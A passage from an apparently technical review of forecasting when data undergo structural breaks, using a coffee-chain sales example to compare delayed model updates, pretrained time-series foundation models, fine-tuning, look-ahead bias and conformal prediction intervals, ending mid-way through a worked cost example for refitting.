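The second network learns from shuffled pairs of historical periods, so it is most likely to handle changes that resemble earlier ones. With PatchTST, PROCEED improved on plain delayed updates by an average of 8% at 24 steps, 5% at 48 and 3% at 96 across five datasets. The benefit of plain updates over none also shrank, from 10% to 6%.

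*Unmix Drift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2027), released in November 2026 for a conference the following February, keeps PROCEED's approach but splits the description of current and past conditions into components before comparing them. The paper's tests use delayed answers and cover all these methods except Act-Now. The table shows some of the paper's mean squared errors for PatchTST, along with PROCEED's original results.

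| Method | Transformer data, 24 steps | 96 steps | Electricity use, 24 steps | 96 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 2.88 | 6.18 | 4.21 | 6.04 |
| Plain delayed updates | 2.09 | 5.77 | 4.14 | 5.79 |
| DSOF, rerun | 9.76 | 6.15 | 4.58 | 10.11 |
| PROCEED, original | 1.74 | 5.56 | 3.96 | 5.64 |
| PROCEED, rerun | 1.98 | 6.83 | 3.94 | 5.66 |
| Unmix Drift | 1.86 | 6.03 | 3.92 | 5.64 |

Li and colleagues report that Unmix Drift beat PROCEED in 44 of 45 settings, by 2.7% on average. But PROCEED often did worse in their rerun than in Zhao and Shen's original paper, while their results for no updates and plain updates match that paper's exactly. Compared with the original PROCEED results, Unmix Drift does better in 28 of the 45 settings, and in only 7 of 15 at the longest horizon. The same comparison reduces its largest reported gain from 12% to about 1%.

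In the rerun, DSOF had higher errors than a PatchTST without updates in 13 of 15 settings. On the transformer data at 24 steps, Lau and colleagues had reported an error of 1.93, but Li and colleagues found 9.76. Either the method is very sensitive to its settings or one of the implementations is faulty.

The tests on these standard datasets also favour updating because the networks trained on only the first fifth of each record and then forecast most of the rest. Weak models gained the most: on electricity use at 24 steps, PROCEED cut the error of an older convolutional network from 57.8 to 5.9, but PatchTST's only from 4.2 to 4.0. A chain with a good model and 52 new observations a year should expect a smaller gain than these papers report, and plain updates on complete targets are the sensible baseline.

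### Does the best training history depend on the horizon?

A longer horizon might also call for a different mix of old and new data. Chalvatzis (2026), in *Which Past Matters?*, tested this on up to 1,000 American stocks, using one Transformer to forecast returns over eight horizons from 5 to 120 minutes. The Transformer was trained on 6, 12 or 24 months of data, chosen by one of twelve rules. Some rules used the latest months, while others sampled months at random, either with equal chances or favouring recent ones. The model was refitted monthly under each rule for 22 test months, giving 264 refits.

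The score is the correlation between the forecast ranking of the stocks and their actual ranking, multiplied by 100. Zero means no skill.

| Training data | 5 min | 15 min | 30 min | 60 min | 120 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest 6 months | 1.35 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| 6 months, recent ones favoured | 1.90 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 24 months, recent ones favoured, extra validation | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.09 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
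| 12 months, equal chances | 1.08 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| 24 months, equal chances | 1.48 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Average forecast of all twelve models | 1.53 | 1.10 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.63 |

Among the individual models, training on six months drawn from a pool of twelve, with recent months favoured, did best at horizons of 5 to 15 minutes. Giving each month an equal chance of being drawn did best at 60 and 120 minutes. Short horizons don't simply need the newest data, since training on the latest six months did worse than the draw favouring recent months at all three of the shortest horizons.

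The evidence for any of these rankings is thin. At 5 minutes, the 95% interval for the winner's advantage over training on the latest six months just includes zero. Chalvatzis reports no such interval for the equal-chance models' lead at the longer horizons. All the models used a single random seed. The average forecast's score at 5 minutes also fell from 3.72 in the first half of 2025 to 0.28 in the second. The design can't isolate the effect of recency, as Chalvatzis acknowledges, because rules that selected more months also used a longer history, and one group used a different validation procedure.

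The horizons are also very short compared with the period the training data cover. A two-hour feedback delay hardly matters to a model refitted once a month, and a lasting break is very unlikely within two hours. The study therefore provides almost no evidence about delayed feedback and breaks within the horizon, the two problems that dominate when forecasting months or years ahead.

The practice of choosing the training history separately for each horizon does carry over, with averaging over several histories as a fallback, though the ranking itself may not. After a fall of 20 packs, old sales data bias a thirteen-week forecast of the level as much as they bias a one-week forecast, so the longer horizon is no reason to keep them. But three years of weekly sales contain only twelve separate thirteen-week periods, and ten years of monthly data contain only five separate 24-month ones. With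 so few independent examples, a long-horizon model may need old data, or data from other shops, to estimate its parameters.

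## Using a pretrained forecaster instead of refitting

A chain with too little recent data for a long-horizon model can use a time-series foundation model, a large neural network that its developers have already trained on a huge collection of series from many fields, often with artificial series added. The model forecasts a new series from that series' history, without re-estimating any parameters (*From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, 2026). Forecasters call this zero-shot forecasting and usually call the input history, or lookback, the context.

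The pretrained forecaster's parameters are fixed, so the chain has nothing to refit. New sales affect the forecast as soon as they enter the context, and the chain doesn't have to wait thirteen weeks for a complete training target. It still has to decide how much history to put in the context, much as it would choose an estimation window for an ordinary model.

### From context to forecast

Laglil, Pracca and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning*, review how these models work. Chronos-2, a model from Amazon with 120 million parameters, goes through four steps:

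1. It subtracts the context's mean, divides by its standard deviation and compresses extreme values.
2. It cuts the result into short stretches, called patches, and adds blank patches for the periods to be forecast.
3. The network fills in the blank patches with a range of quantiles for each period.
4. It reverses the first step, which turns the output back into packs of coffee.

Steps 1 and 4 together are a form of reversible instance normalization. *Severe but Harmless* (Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye, 2026) shows that a shift in level therefore does no harm once all the data in the context come from after the shift. If coffee sales fall from 100 packs to 80, a 52-week context will contain only sales from after the drop a year later.

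Ten weeks after the drop, 42 of the 52 weeks in the context are still at the old level. The context's mean is 96 packs, and subtracting it does not remove the drop from the data. Whether the forecast settles near 80 packs depends on what the network learned in pretraining.

### When the context contains a break

A network can be trained to handle a change within its context without further updates to its parameters. Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, trained transformers on artificial sequences of 30 observations in which a linear relationship changed once, at a random point. When the networks were not given the date of the change, their error rose to almost ten times its usual level just after it, then recovered over the next several observations. Networks that were given the date one step after the change recovered at once.

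The networks given only a range of possible break dates forecast almost as well as Bayesian averaging over all those dates. In another test, where the new coefficients were roughly the old ones with the sign reversed, the network still used the old data to estimate the new relationship. But every training sequence contained exactly one break, always in the middle third, and a general-purpose model has not been trained specifically on such sequences.

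A general model may adapt too little. *Foundations without Fundamentals* (Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three pretrained models on simple trends and cycles. On a measure of pull towards the context's historical mean, where 0.5 is ideal, Chronos-2 scored 0.69, Toto 0.66 and Moirai 0.80. Ten weeks after the coffee shop's break, the same tendency would pull forecasts up towards 96 packs.

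Another test, *TS-Fault* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), inserted faults, including regime changes, into the contexts of 21 models on six datasets. The pretrained models were the most accurate on clean data and the most fragile under faults. However, the test left the outcomes to be forecast unchanged, so each inserted break was a false signal. A model that follows real breaks quickly would tend to do badly here.

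Few tests put a lasting shift in level into a pretrained model's context and measure how quickly its forecasts recover. The SynForecast break test could measure this, but none of its three methods was a pretrained model. *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing* (2026) points out that most tests of changing data compare naturally occurring periods, so researchers cannot vary the size of the change.

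Lin, Zuo and colleagues (2026) ran controlled tests in *Beyond Average Error through Oracle-Informed Stress Tests for Time-Series Forecasting*. In one, they strengthened the links between eight artificial series and compared each model's forecasts with the best possible ones. For Chronos-2 and two networks trained on the data before the change, only 1% to 3% of the increase in expected error came from worse forecasts. The rest came from the series becoming less predictable, which no refit could have prevented. If the level of the series shifted instead, better forecasts could remove most of the added error.

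### Cutting the context or keeping it

If the chain cuts the coffee shop's context to the ten weeks since the break, it removes the old level from the input, but also the data from last Christmas. Traffic forecasts show how much such a loss can matter. Bishi and colleagues used Chronos-2 and Google's TimesFM to forecast vehicle flow at 716 sensors up to three hours ahead. The table gives the models' mean absolute errors at weekends, in vehicles per 15 minutes.

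| Context | Chronos-2 | TimesFM |
|---|---|---|
| 128 hours | 26.1 | 23.8 |
| 48 hours | 26.8 | 23.1 |
| 24 hours | 29.8 | 33.2 |

Cutting the context to 48 hours made little difference, but cutting it to 24 hours made the forecasts much worse. A plain historical average did better than any of these, with an error of 21.6.

Chronos-2's error was 67% higher on Saturdays than on weekdays, but only 2% higher on Sundays. The 128-hour context covers just over five days, so on a Saturday it contains almost nothing from the previous weekend, while on a Sunday it includes the day before. A longer context might therefore have solved the problem, but Bishi and colleagues tried only shorter ones.

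Lengthening the context improves accuracy only up to a limit. In *Probabilistic Forecasting for Building Energy Systems using Time-Series Foundation Models* (2025), accuracy improved as the context grew to 480 observations. At 1,920 observations, the error of TimesFM rose sharply, probably because it had been pretrained on contexts of at most 512. Newer models accept longer contexts, such as Chronos-2, which can take 8,192 observations.

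The chain could also keep the old weeks and correct them with an estimate from other shops, as it could for an ordinary model. The context would then look like a stable series at 80 packs with its Christmas peak intact. A simpler hedge would be to average the forecasts from several context lengths. There is little direct evidence for either approach with pretrained models, but both take little computation to back-test because each new context needs only a new forecast.

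#### Supplying the date

When the date of a break is available, the chain may be able to include it in the input. Dudley and colleagues tried this with TabPFN, a pretrained model for tabular data, on records of infectious diseases in Thailand around changes in government policy. They added a column giving each observation's distance from the policy change and included other policy changes as examples. This reduced the mean absolute error by about 25% for forecasts made shortly before a change. The advantage faded once the change was visible in the new data.

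The chain could do the same with a rival's opening date and sales records from earlier openings. According to *WhatIf-Bench* (2026), the newest foundation models can use such extra variables without further training, though they may not use them fully. Ghoroghchian and colleagues forecast the level of the Delaware River using readings taken 100 miles away, which change about 14 hours earlier. Adding these readings improved a small trained linear model by 24% and Chronos-2 by only 6%, but Chronos-2 had been more accurate without them, and the two models ended up almost equally accurate.

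### How much data a trained model needs to catch up

The main argument for a pretrained model is that it has already learned common patterns, such as weekly cycles, that a new model would have to learn from the chain's own data. *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?* (Jerome and Simon, 2026) measured how much data ordinary methods need to match pretrained models. It ran 8,100 experiments on 30 datasets, comparing six pretrained models with four ordinary methods: seasonal naive, exponential smoothing, ARIMA and XGBoost. The ordinary methods trained on 2% to 100% of the available training data.

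On 16 datasets, the best pretrained model beat the ordinary methods at every training size, with no further training. On six others, an ordinary method caught up using 5% or less of the training data, and on the remaining eight it needed at least 20%. The next table gives some of the scaled errors (MASE) when the ordinary methods could use all the training data.

| Data | Best pretrained model, zero-shot | Best ordinary method |
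|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian counts, hourly | 0.38 | 1.29 |
| Electricity use, hourly | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Retail sales, weekly | 0.227 | 0.232 |
| US economic data, monthly | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Hospital data, monthly | 1.22 | 0.83 |

Jerome and Simon recommend starting with a zero-shot model for seasonal series with fewer than 700 training observations, such as three years of weekly coffee sales. But on five of the ten datasets that met these conditions, an ordinary method began to outperform the pretrained models as the history grew. For other series, simple features of the data could not predict which approach would perform better, so a forecaster has to test both.

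The results are weaker evidence that pretrained models can replace refitting than they appear, because the study never refit the ordinary methods. Those methods trained on the first 60% of each record and forecast the last 20%, while the pretrained models always had the full recent history as context. Exponential smoothing and ARIMA also received that history when forecasting, but their parameters came from at most 200 older observations. Jerome and Simon also reduced each panel to one average series, which rules out a global model trained on the whole panel.

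#### Accuracy and intervals

Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas (2026), in *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models*, tested six pretrained models on three series. On Polish electricity demand, Chronos-2's error four weeks ahead was 6.4%, against 19% for an ARIMA model. The comparison somewhat overstates the pretrained models' advantage, because the baselines did not include a seasonal naive forecast. On an American stock index one day ahead, the pretrained models did no better than a random walk.

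Models with good point forecasts did not always produce good intervals. On second-by-second traffic counts, TimesFM's 80% intervals contained almost exactly 80% of outcomes ten seconds ahead, but only about 7% over half an hour, compared with about 24% for Moirai. Chronos-2 and TiRex, a recurrent model, stayed within six percentage points of 80% coverage at every horizon. The record was long enough for only two tests at the half-hour horizon, so the half-hour figures are rough. Michael and colleagues leave concept drift to future work, so the chain can't learn from their results which intervals would stay reliable after a break.

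#### When a small dedicated model is as good

A model trained on data that include the conditions it must forecast can still be a better choice than a pretrained one. On all three of Bishi and colleagues' traffic datasets, networks trained on the sensors' own records had lower errors than either pretrained model. On the difficult weekends, one of these networks had an error of 16.2. When its training data left out weekends, its error rose to 24.7, about the same as the pretrained models'.

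In *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?*, Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues (2025) argue for small models using two years of daily electricity use from one home. A network with 49,500 parameters, trained from scratch, had a mean absolute error of 4.28, compared with 4.49 for TimesFM, which has 500 million parameters and received extra training on the same data.

This result shows that a small model can compete with a pretrained one 10,000 times its size, but it is weak evidence for small models in general. Each test used 128 days of context to forecast the next 128, so two years of data from one home provide very few independent tests. In the same study, TiRex had an error of 3.78 at this context and horizon without extra training, although the test dates may have differed.

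### Fine-tuning

The chain can also fine-tune a pretrained model, which means continuing to train it on the chain's own data. Full fine-tuning changes every parameter, while LoRA freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of additional ones.

Laglil and colleagues compared these options on 95 combinations of dataset, frequency and horizon. The table shows the quantile error of Chronos-2 relative to a seasonal naive forecast.

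| Size of dataset | Zero-shot | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.423 | 0.477 | 0.577 |
| Medium | 0.364 | 0.357 | 0.387 |
| Large | 0.310 | 0.301 | 0.322 |

On average, LoRA improved the forecasts by 2% to 3% on medium and large datasets but made them 13% worse on small ones. Full fine-tuning made them worse on average at every size, perhaps partly because Laglil and colleagues used the same settings for every dataset. They write in the abstract that fine-tuning "consistently improves" accuracy, but these averages do not support that.

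Jerome and Simon found even less benefit on their single series. LoRA beat the best zero-shot model by more than 5% on three of the 30 datasets and was more than 5% worse on 11. On one weekly dataset, it raised the error by 52%. A chain with thousands of series is more like the larger datasets, where LoRA helped a little.

After a break, however, even a large chain has few relevant observations, and fine-tuning on older data could fit the model to conditions that no longer hold. In a related method, Bishi and colleagues trained an adapter for Chronos-2 on weekday traffic and then let the adapter adjust to each new context. This reduced the quantile error by 13% on weekdays but raised the mean absolute error at weekends from 26.1 to 27.8. A chain that fine-tunes a model also has to decide again when to retrain and how to weight the data.

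### Models trained on the future

A pretrained model can make a back-test misleading even if its context contains only data available at the time. Suppose the chain tests a model on spring 2020, using sales up to February as the context. If the developers trained the model on data up to 2024, its parameters may already reflect how the pandemic affected sales. The model could appear robust to a break that was in its training data. This is look-ahead bias, and keeping the chain's own sales private doesn't prevent it, because other series include the effects of the same event.

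In *Does Training on Future Data Pay?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (September 2026) measured the effect with five small foundation models. Each model had a separate version for every year, trained only on financial data up to the end of that year. For example, they compared forecasts of 2010 stock returns from the version trained on data through 2009 with forecasts from the versions trained through 2010, 2011 and 2012. All four versions received the same past returns as input.

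Training on future data usually made the forecasts worse. Among versions trained on American returns, the later ones had higher errors in 18 of 20 combinations of model and horizon, with a median increase of 5.9% of the MSFE of a simple historical average. Adding one more year of data from before the forecast date lowered the average error by 0.7 points on the same scale, while adding the next year, which included the forecast period, raised it by 5.7 points. With training data from around the world, the later versions had lower errors, by a median of 1.4 points.

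So the bias can go either way, but stock returns are a special case. They are so hard to predict that a model may learn little that is useful from future data, whereas a lasting shift in level would be much easier to learn. Each version was also trained separately, so some of the differences could come from the training itself. Chen and colleagues averaged over many years and did not look specifically at breaks, so their result gives the chain little reason to trust a back-test on the pandemic.

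Public benchmarks can also overlap with pretraining data. Bishi and colleagues report that two of their three traffic datasets appear in at least one public pretraining collection, and that they could not check the pretraining data for Chronos-2 and TimesFM. Laglil and colleagues say that Chronos-2 was trained on part of the benchmark they used.

The chain can avoid the bias by testing a model only on dates after its training data end. If those data ended a year ago, that leaves four separate thirteen-week periods, and most shops may have had no break in that time. The chain can learn more from this short record by testing the shops where something changed, such as those where a rival opened, separately from the rest.

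## Keeping prediction intervals valid after a break

A 90% prediction interval should contain the outcome nine times in ten. Forecasters usually set its width from the model's past errors, but errors tend to be larger after a break.

The coffee shop's weekly noise has a standard deviation of 20 packs. If it is normally distributed, the 90% interval is 100 plus or minus 1.645 × 20, which runs from 67 to 133 packs. If the level falls to 80 and nobody corrects the forecast, the share of weeks inside the interval drops to

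Φ(2.645) − Φ(−0.645) = 0.996 − 0.260 = 0.74,

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. Sales now fall below 67 packs in about one week in four, compared with one in twenty before.

A smaller break can damage the intervals while the point forecasts still look acceptable. A fall of 10 packs raises the typical error by only 12%, from 20 packs to 22.4, but it raises the miss rate of a 90% interval from 10% to 14% and doubles that of a 99% interval. Zanotti's retraining tests on M5 showed a mild form of this effect, with skipped refits hurting quantile forecasts more than point forecasts.

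Yearly averages hide the problem here too. If sales fall by 20 packs after week 46 of a test year, coverage for the whole year is still 88%.

### Setting the width from past errors

Conformal prediction sets the width without assuming that the noise is normal, and it works with any forecasting model. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, describe the simplest version, split conformal prediction. With a year of held-out data, the chain would do the following:

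1. It fits the model to older data and holds back the latest 52 weeks.
2. It forecasts each of those weeks and records the absolute error.
3. It multiplies 53 by 0.9, rounds up to 48, and takes the 48th smallest error.
4. It adds that error to the next forecast and subtracts it to get the interval.

The method assumes that the 52 old errors and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The next error then has the same chance of taking any of the 53 ranks, so the chance that it is no larger than the 48th smallest old error is at least 48/53, or 90.6%. This holds even if the model is inaccurate, although its intervals will be wider.

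After a break, the errors are no longer exchangeable, because the next error is likely to be among the largest. The next table shows the coverage of the coffee shop's 90% intervals after a fall of 20 packs, when the forecast stays at 100 and the record holds 90 errors from before the break. The middle columns assume that the errors follow their expected distributions.

| Weeks since the break | All errors count equally | Each error counts 0.95 times the next | Only errors since the break |
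|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74% | 74% | no interval yet |
| 10 | 76% | 83% | 91% |
| 26 | 79% | 88% | 93% |
| 52 | 82% | 89% | 91% |

Using only the errors since the break restores coverage soonest, but a 90% interval needs at least nine of them. With ten, the half-width is the largest error, typically about 50 packs, so it depends heavily on one bad week.

### Giving recent errors more weight

Barber and colleagues replace the ordinary ranking with a weighted one. They give each past error a weight between 0 and 1, and treat the unknown next error as infinitely large, with a weight of 1. The half-width is the first error, counting up from the smallest, at which the summed weights reach 90% of the total.

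They prove that the coverage lost is at most

(sum of *w*ᵢ × *d*ᵢ) / (1 + sum of *w*ᵢ),

where *w*ᵢ is the weight on past error *i*. The distance *d*ᵢ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the joint distribution of the errors would change if error *i* swapped places with the next one. If nothing has changed, every *d*ᵢ is zero and the weights cost no coverage. The guarantee applies to each forecast, averaged over the randomness in the data, so the chain doesn't have to wait for a long run of forecasts.

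Soon after a break, however, the bound is weak. If each observation counts ρ times as much as the next and the break happened *k* periods ago, the loss of coverage is at most ρ^*k*. With ρ at 0.95, the bound is 60 percentage points after ten weeks, so the guaranteed coverage is only 30%. The bound takes more than a year to fall to 5 points. The coffee shop's intervals do much better than the bound because its old errors are still fairly similar to its new ones.

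Discounting faster would help, but a 90% interval becomes infinitely wide if ρ is below 0.9, because the imaginary error always has at least 1 − ρ of the total weight.

The proof also requires the forecaster to fix the weights in advance. A chain can base them on the date a rival opened if it knows that date from a source other than its sales data, but the simple bound no longer applies if it estimates the date from those same sales.

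#### Weighting the model as well

Barber and colleagues tested the method on simulated regressions with 2,000 observations, either with no change or with two abrupt changes in the coefficients. They also tested it on 3,444 observations of electricity transfers between two Australian states, where the noise rose and later fell. All tests used full conformal prediction, a slower version that needs no held-out data, with ρ = 0.99. The table gives coverage and average width for 90% intervals.

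| Method | No change | Two breaks | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 90.0%, width 3.31 | 83.5%, width 5.99 | 85.2%, width 0.565 |
| Weighted errors | 90.7%, width 3.39 | 88.4%, width 6.83 | 89.0%, width 0.606 |
| Weighted errors and model | 90.7%, width 3.42 | 90.6%, width 4.13 | 89.3%, width 0.527 |

Weighting the errors alone restored most of the lost coverage by widening the intervals. Also weighting the data used to fit the model improved the forecasts, which made the intervals narrower than the originals.

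For the coffee shop, an interval centred on 100 needs a half-width of 46 packs to cover 90% of weeks after the fall, while one centred on a corrected forecast of 80 needs only 33. The chain can get the same narrower interval from an uncorrected model by using signed errors. Once it has recorded enough errors since the fall, their 5th and 95th percentiles are about −53 and +13, which turns a forecast of 100 into an interval from 47 to 113.

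### Adjusting the width after each hit or miss

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, use the interval's own record of hits and misses. Their method keeps a working miss rate, α*ₜ*, and updates it after every outcome:

α*ₜ*₊₁ = α*ₜ* + γ × (α − err*ₜ*).

Here α is the target miss rate, errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit, and γ is the step size. A miss lowers the working miss rate and widens the next interval, while a hit narrows it slightly.

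The next table applies this rule to the sales from the CUSUM example, starting in the first week after the drop. The forecast stays at 100, γ is 0.05, and the widths come from the normal distribution of errors before the break.

| Week | Working miss rate | Interval | Sales | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10.0% | 100 ± 33 | 66 | miss |
| 6 | 5.5% | 100 ± 38 | 103 | hit |
| 7 | 6.0% | 100 ± 38 | 58 | miss |
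| 8 | 1.5% | 100 ± 49 | 85 | hit |
| 9 | 2.0% | 100 ± 47 | 99 | hit |
| 10 | 2.5% | 100 ± 45 | 51 | miss |
| 11 | −2.0% | unlimited | 91 | hit |

By week 8 the interval is about as wide as it should be. The miss in week 10 pushes the working rate below zero, and the interval is infinitely wide for five weeks, until the rate is positive again. Gibbs and Candès used a step size γ of 0.005, which avoids such jumps but adapts slowly. With that step size, the first miss would widen the coffee interval by less than half a pack.

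Their guarantee holds for any data, however they change. Over *T* forecasts, the actual miss rate differs from the target by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γ*T*),

where α₁ is the starting rate. With γ at 0.05, the bound is 37 percentage points after a year of weekly forecasts and takes more than seven years to fall to 5. With γ at 0.005, it takes about 70 years. Actual miss rates usually settle much sooner, but the formula shows how long a period the guarantee needs.

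The guarantee also doesn't apply to any particular week. Intervals that are too narrow for one month and infinitely wide the next can average out to the right coverage rate. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) therefore describes the guarantee as weaker than the one for exchangeable data.

Daily financial data suit the method better. Gibbs and Candès tested it on the volatility of 12 stocks and measured coverage over two-year stretches. Coverage stayed close to 90% throughout, including for Fannie Mae during the 2008 crisis, when intervals with a fixed working rate failed badly. Gibbs and Candès chose the four stocks shown in the main paper because the fixed method had clearly failed on them, so those four exaggerate the method's usual benefit.

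### What a thirteen-week delay does

When the chain forecasts thirteen weeks ahead, it sets the intervals for the first thirteen weeks after a break before seeing any sales at the new level. It can only widen those intervals in advance to allow for the chance of a break.

New errors then arrive every week, but at first they come from forecasts made before the break. If the chain has since refitted the model, these errors may be larger than those of its current forecasts. The first nine errors from forecasts made after the break are not all available until week 22. *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting* (Wang and Hyndman, 2024) shows that neighbouring long-horizon errors are usually correlated, so these nine may contain less information than nine uncorrelated errors would.

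El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, analyze how the delay affects the update rule. At a horizon of thirteen weeks, the rule splits into thirteen separate sequences. The result for week 1 changes the working rate for week 14, which changes the rate for week 27, and so on. Each sequence updates only four times a year, so the six updates in the coffee example would take 78 weeks.

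The bound on the long-run miss rate also becomes thirteen times larger. With γ at 0.05, it would take 95 years of weekly data to guarantee a miss rate within 5 percentage points of the target. A rolling window of recent errors adapts faster because all thirteen sequences can use each new error as soon as it arrives.

El Halabi and Brandt simulated sudden shifts in the mean and in the noise, with delays of up to 40 steps. Longer delays made coverage drop further, but their effect on how long the drop lasted was less regular.

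Even without a break, a long delay can make recent errors less useful. El Halabi and Brandt consider the case where each error carries over part of the one before, and compare the delay with the time the correlation takes to fade. That time is about two steps when the correlation between neighbouring errors is 0.6. When the delay was longer than the fading time, small values of γ generally worked best, because reacting to old misses mostly added noise.

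A chain that forecasts every week of the next quarter can adjust the intervals for each horizon separately. *Adaptive Conformal Inference for Multi-Step Ahead Time-Series Forecasting Online* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2024) gives each horizon its own target miss rate and step size. The one-week intervals can then adapt quickly, before the outcomes of the thirteen-week forecasts are known.

### Restarting at a known break

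When the date of a break is known, the chain can discard the old errors and start again. Li (2026), in *Announced Breaks Separate Conformal Reliability from Frequency Calibration*, studies this for breaks announced in advance, such as Australia's move to five-minute settlement in its electricity market on 1 October 2021. A 90% interval fixed before the change covered only 51.5% of the next 400 days.

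Li distinguishes two aims. Someone ordering next week's coffee needs the next interval to have a 90% chance of covering. Someone reviewing the past quarter wants 10% of its outcomes to have been misses. Each aim favours a different restart:

- **For the next interval:** Li recalculates the width from only the errors since the break. After a simulated shift of five standard deviations, coverage at the 50th forecast was within 3.5 percentage points of 90% on average. The best of five adaptive methods that didn't use the date was within 5.2 points, and ordinary adaptive conformal inference was within 8.1.
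- **For a finished period:** Li resets the adaptive method's width at the break and lets it take larger steps for a while. After a two-standard-deviation shift, the miss rate over the first 50 forecasts was within 0.8 points of 10% on average, compared with 3.2 without the reset.

The coffee shop's fall is too small for the second restart to help. It raises the half-width needed for 90% coverage by 13 packs, or 1.06 standard deviations of the old absolute errors. In Li's simulations, the second restart brought no gain for increases up to and including that size, while recalculating from new errors improved the next interval at every size tested.

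Restarting when little has changed discards useful data. With no break, the restarted intervals' coverage was off the 90% target by 3.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 for one of the adaptive methods. After 38 interest-rate decisions by the US Federal Reserve, restarting did worse than all five adaptive methods. Of nine real announced breaks, only the Australian one was large enough for the test to detect a gain from restarting.

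Even there, no method had repaired the intervals by the 50th day. Kept at that day's widths, every method's intervals would have covered less than 45% of the remaining days. A width based on 49 new errors should cover far more than that if conditions stay the same, so the errors probably kept growing after the rule change.

A panel of related series can shorten the wait for post-break errors, as it does for new training data. If a hundred shops have the same break and similar error distributions, they provide a hundred one-week-ahead errors in a single week, though a shock shared across the shops would distort the width of the prediction intervals.

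When the date of the break is unknown, a drift test can trigger the restart. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (Liang, Ren and Chen, 2026) analyses a method in which each round of forecasts uses calibration errors only from the round before.

#### When old regimes return

If regimes come back, the errors from each one can be kept separately instead of discarded. *Conformal Prediction for Time-series Forecasting with Change Points* (Sun and Yu, 2025) does this, using a model to estimate the probability of each regime. The method builds an interval for each regime from that regime's own errors and working miss rate, then combines the intervals for the most probable regimes.

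They compared it with adaptive conformal inference on six datasets. The table shows coverage and average interval width for four of the datasets, with a target coverage of 90%.

| Data | Adaptive conformal inference | Separate errors for each regime |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated system with three regimes | 89.9%, width 6.40 | 95.0%, width 2.45 |
| Road traffic | 90.0%, width 27.8 | 92.4%, width 7.9 |
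| Electricity use | 89.8%, width 46 | 91.2%, width 140 |
| Movements of honey bees | 86.3%, width 4.79 | 92.6%, width 0.79 |

Sun and Yu report that the regime method had significantly better validity than the adaptive method on every dataset, but they count any coverage below 90% as a failure. The adaptive method's coverage was within one percentage point of 90% on five of the six datasets. The regime method's clearer advantage is its narrower intervals on every dataset except electricity use, where its intervals were on average three times as wide. Widths varied enormously between electricity series, so that average is not very informative.

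When Sun and Yu deliberately mislabelled half of the regimes in the simulated data, coverage hardly changed and the intervals became 4% to 11% wider. The method suits changes that recur, such as holidays, promotions or a second round of roadworks. It has no past errors to draw on for a new change, such as a rival opening for the first time. Sun and Yu also say that it adapts more slowly when changes are frequent or unpredictable.

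### Modelling the break itself

A forecaster can also build the break into the model and let uncertainty about the break widen the intervals. Katz (2026), in *Directional-Shift Dirichlet ARMA Models for Compositional Time Series with Structural Break Intervention*, tests this on Airbnb data from the pandemic. The data are compositional, meaning each observation is a set of shares that add up to one. These are the shares of bookings made less than a month ahead, one month ahead, and so on up to nine months or more.

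Katz compares two ways of modelling the March 2020 break. The first, a fixed effect, moves all the shares to a new level at once. The second estimates the direction and size of the shift, along with an S-shaped curve for how quickly it happens. The table shows coverage for 80% intervals and a measure of point error suited to shares.

| Months ahead | Forecasts | Coverage, fixed effect | Coverage, gradual break | Point error, fixed effect | Point error, gradual break |
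|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 66.1% | 79.6% | 0.932 | 0.921 |
| 3 | 20 | 57.5% | 75.0% | 0.910 | 0.947 |
| 6 | 8 | 56.3% | 75.0% | 0.664 | 0.768 |

The fixed effect gave point forecasts about as good one month ahead and better at the longer horizons, but its intervals were much too narrow. Katz attributes this to the assumption that the whole change happened at once, which left out the uncertainty about how much of the change was still to come. A model with no break term had even worse coverage, between 39% and 54%.

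The samples are very small. The forecasts have only seven starting months, from July 2020 to January 2021, and cover four regions going through the same pandemic. The six-month figures use only two starting months per region. The advantage at the one-month horizon is more convincing because it appeared in all four regions.

This result did not carry over to Katz's other test, on how long guests stayed. The share of stays of 28 nights or more jumped in 2020 and then partly fell back. A curve that only rises cannot follow that pattern. Over 21 one-month-ahead forecasts, coverage was 85.7% for the gradual break and 83.0% for the fixed effect, and the fixed effect had the lower point error. In simulations where 80% of the shift later reversed, the gradual model's coverage fell from 79% to 73%. A coffee forecast that treated the fifteen weeks of roadworks as a lasting change could lose coverage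 in the same way when the road reopened.

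## Choosing between a schedule, an alarm and reweighting

A refit is worthwhile when the stale model is likely to lose more money before the next chance to refit than the refit would cost. That cost includes computing, staff time to check the new version, and the risk that it forecasts worse than the old one. The risk is greatest when the chain has little new data to fit.

### A worked example

Suppose the chain reviews its coffee model once a month. A refit takes $600 of staff time, and the chain values the risk of a worse model at $400, which makes $1,000. If the level of sales has shifted, the stale model loses $1,500 a month in wasted stock and missed sales. A break happens in 5% of months. The chain's alarm goes off in 80% of the months with a break, and also in some months without one. The chance that an alarm is genuine is therefore

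(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × false-alarm rate).

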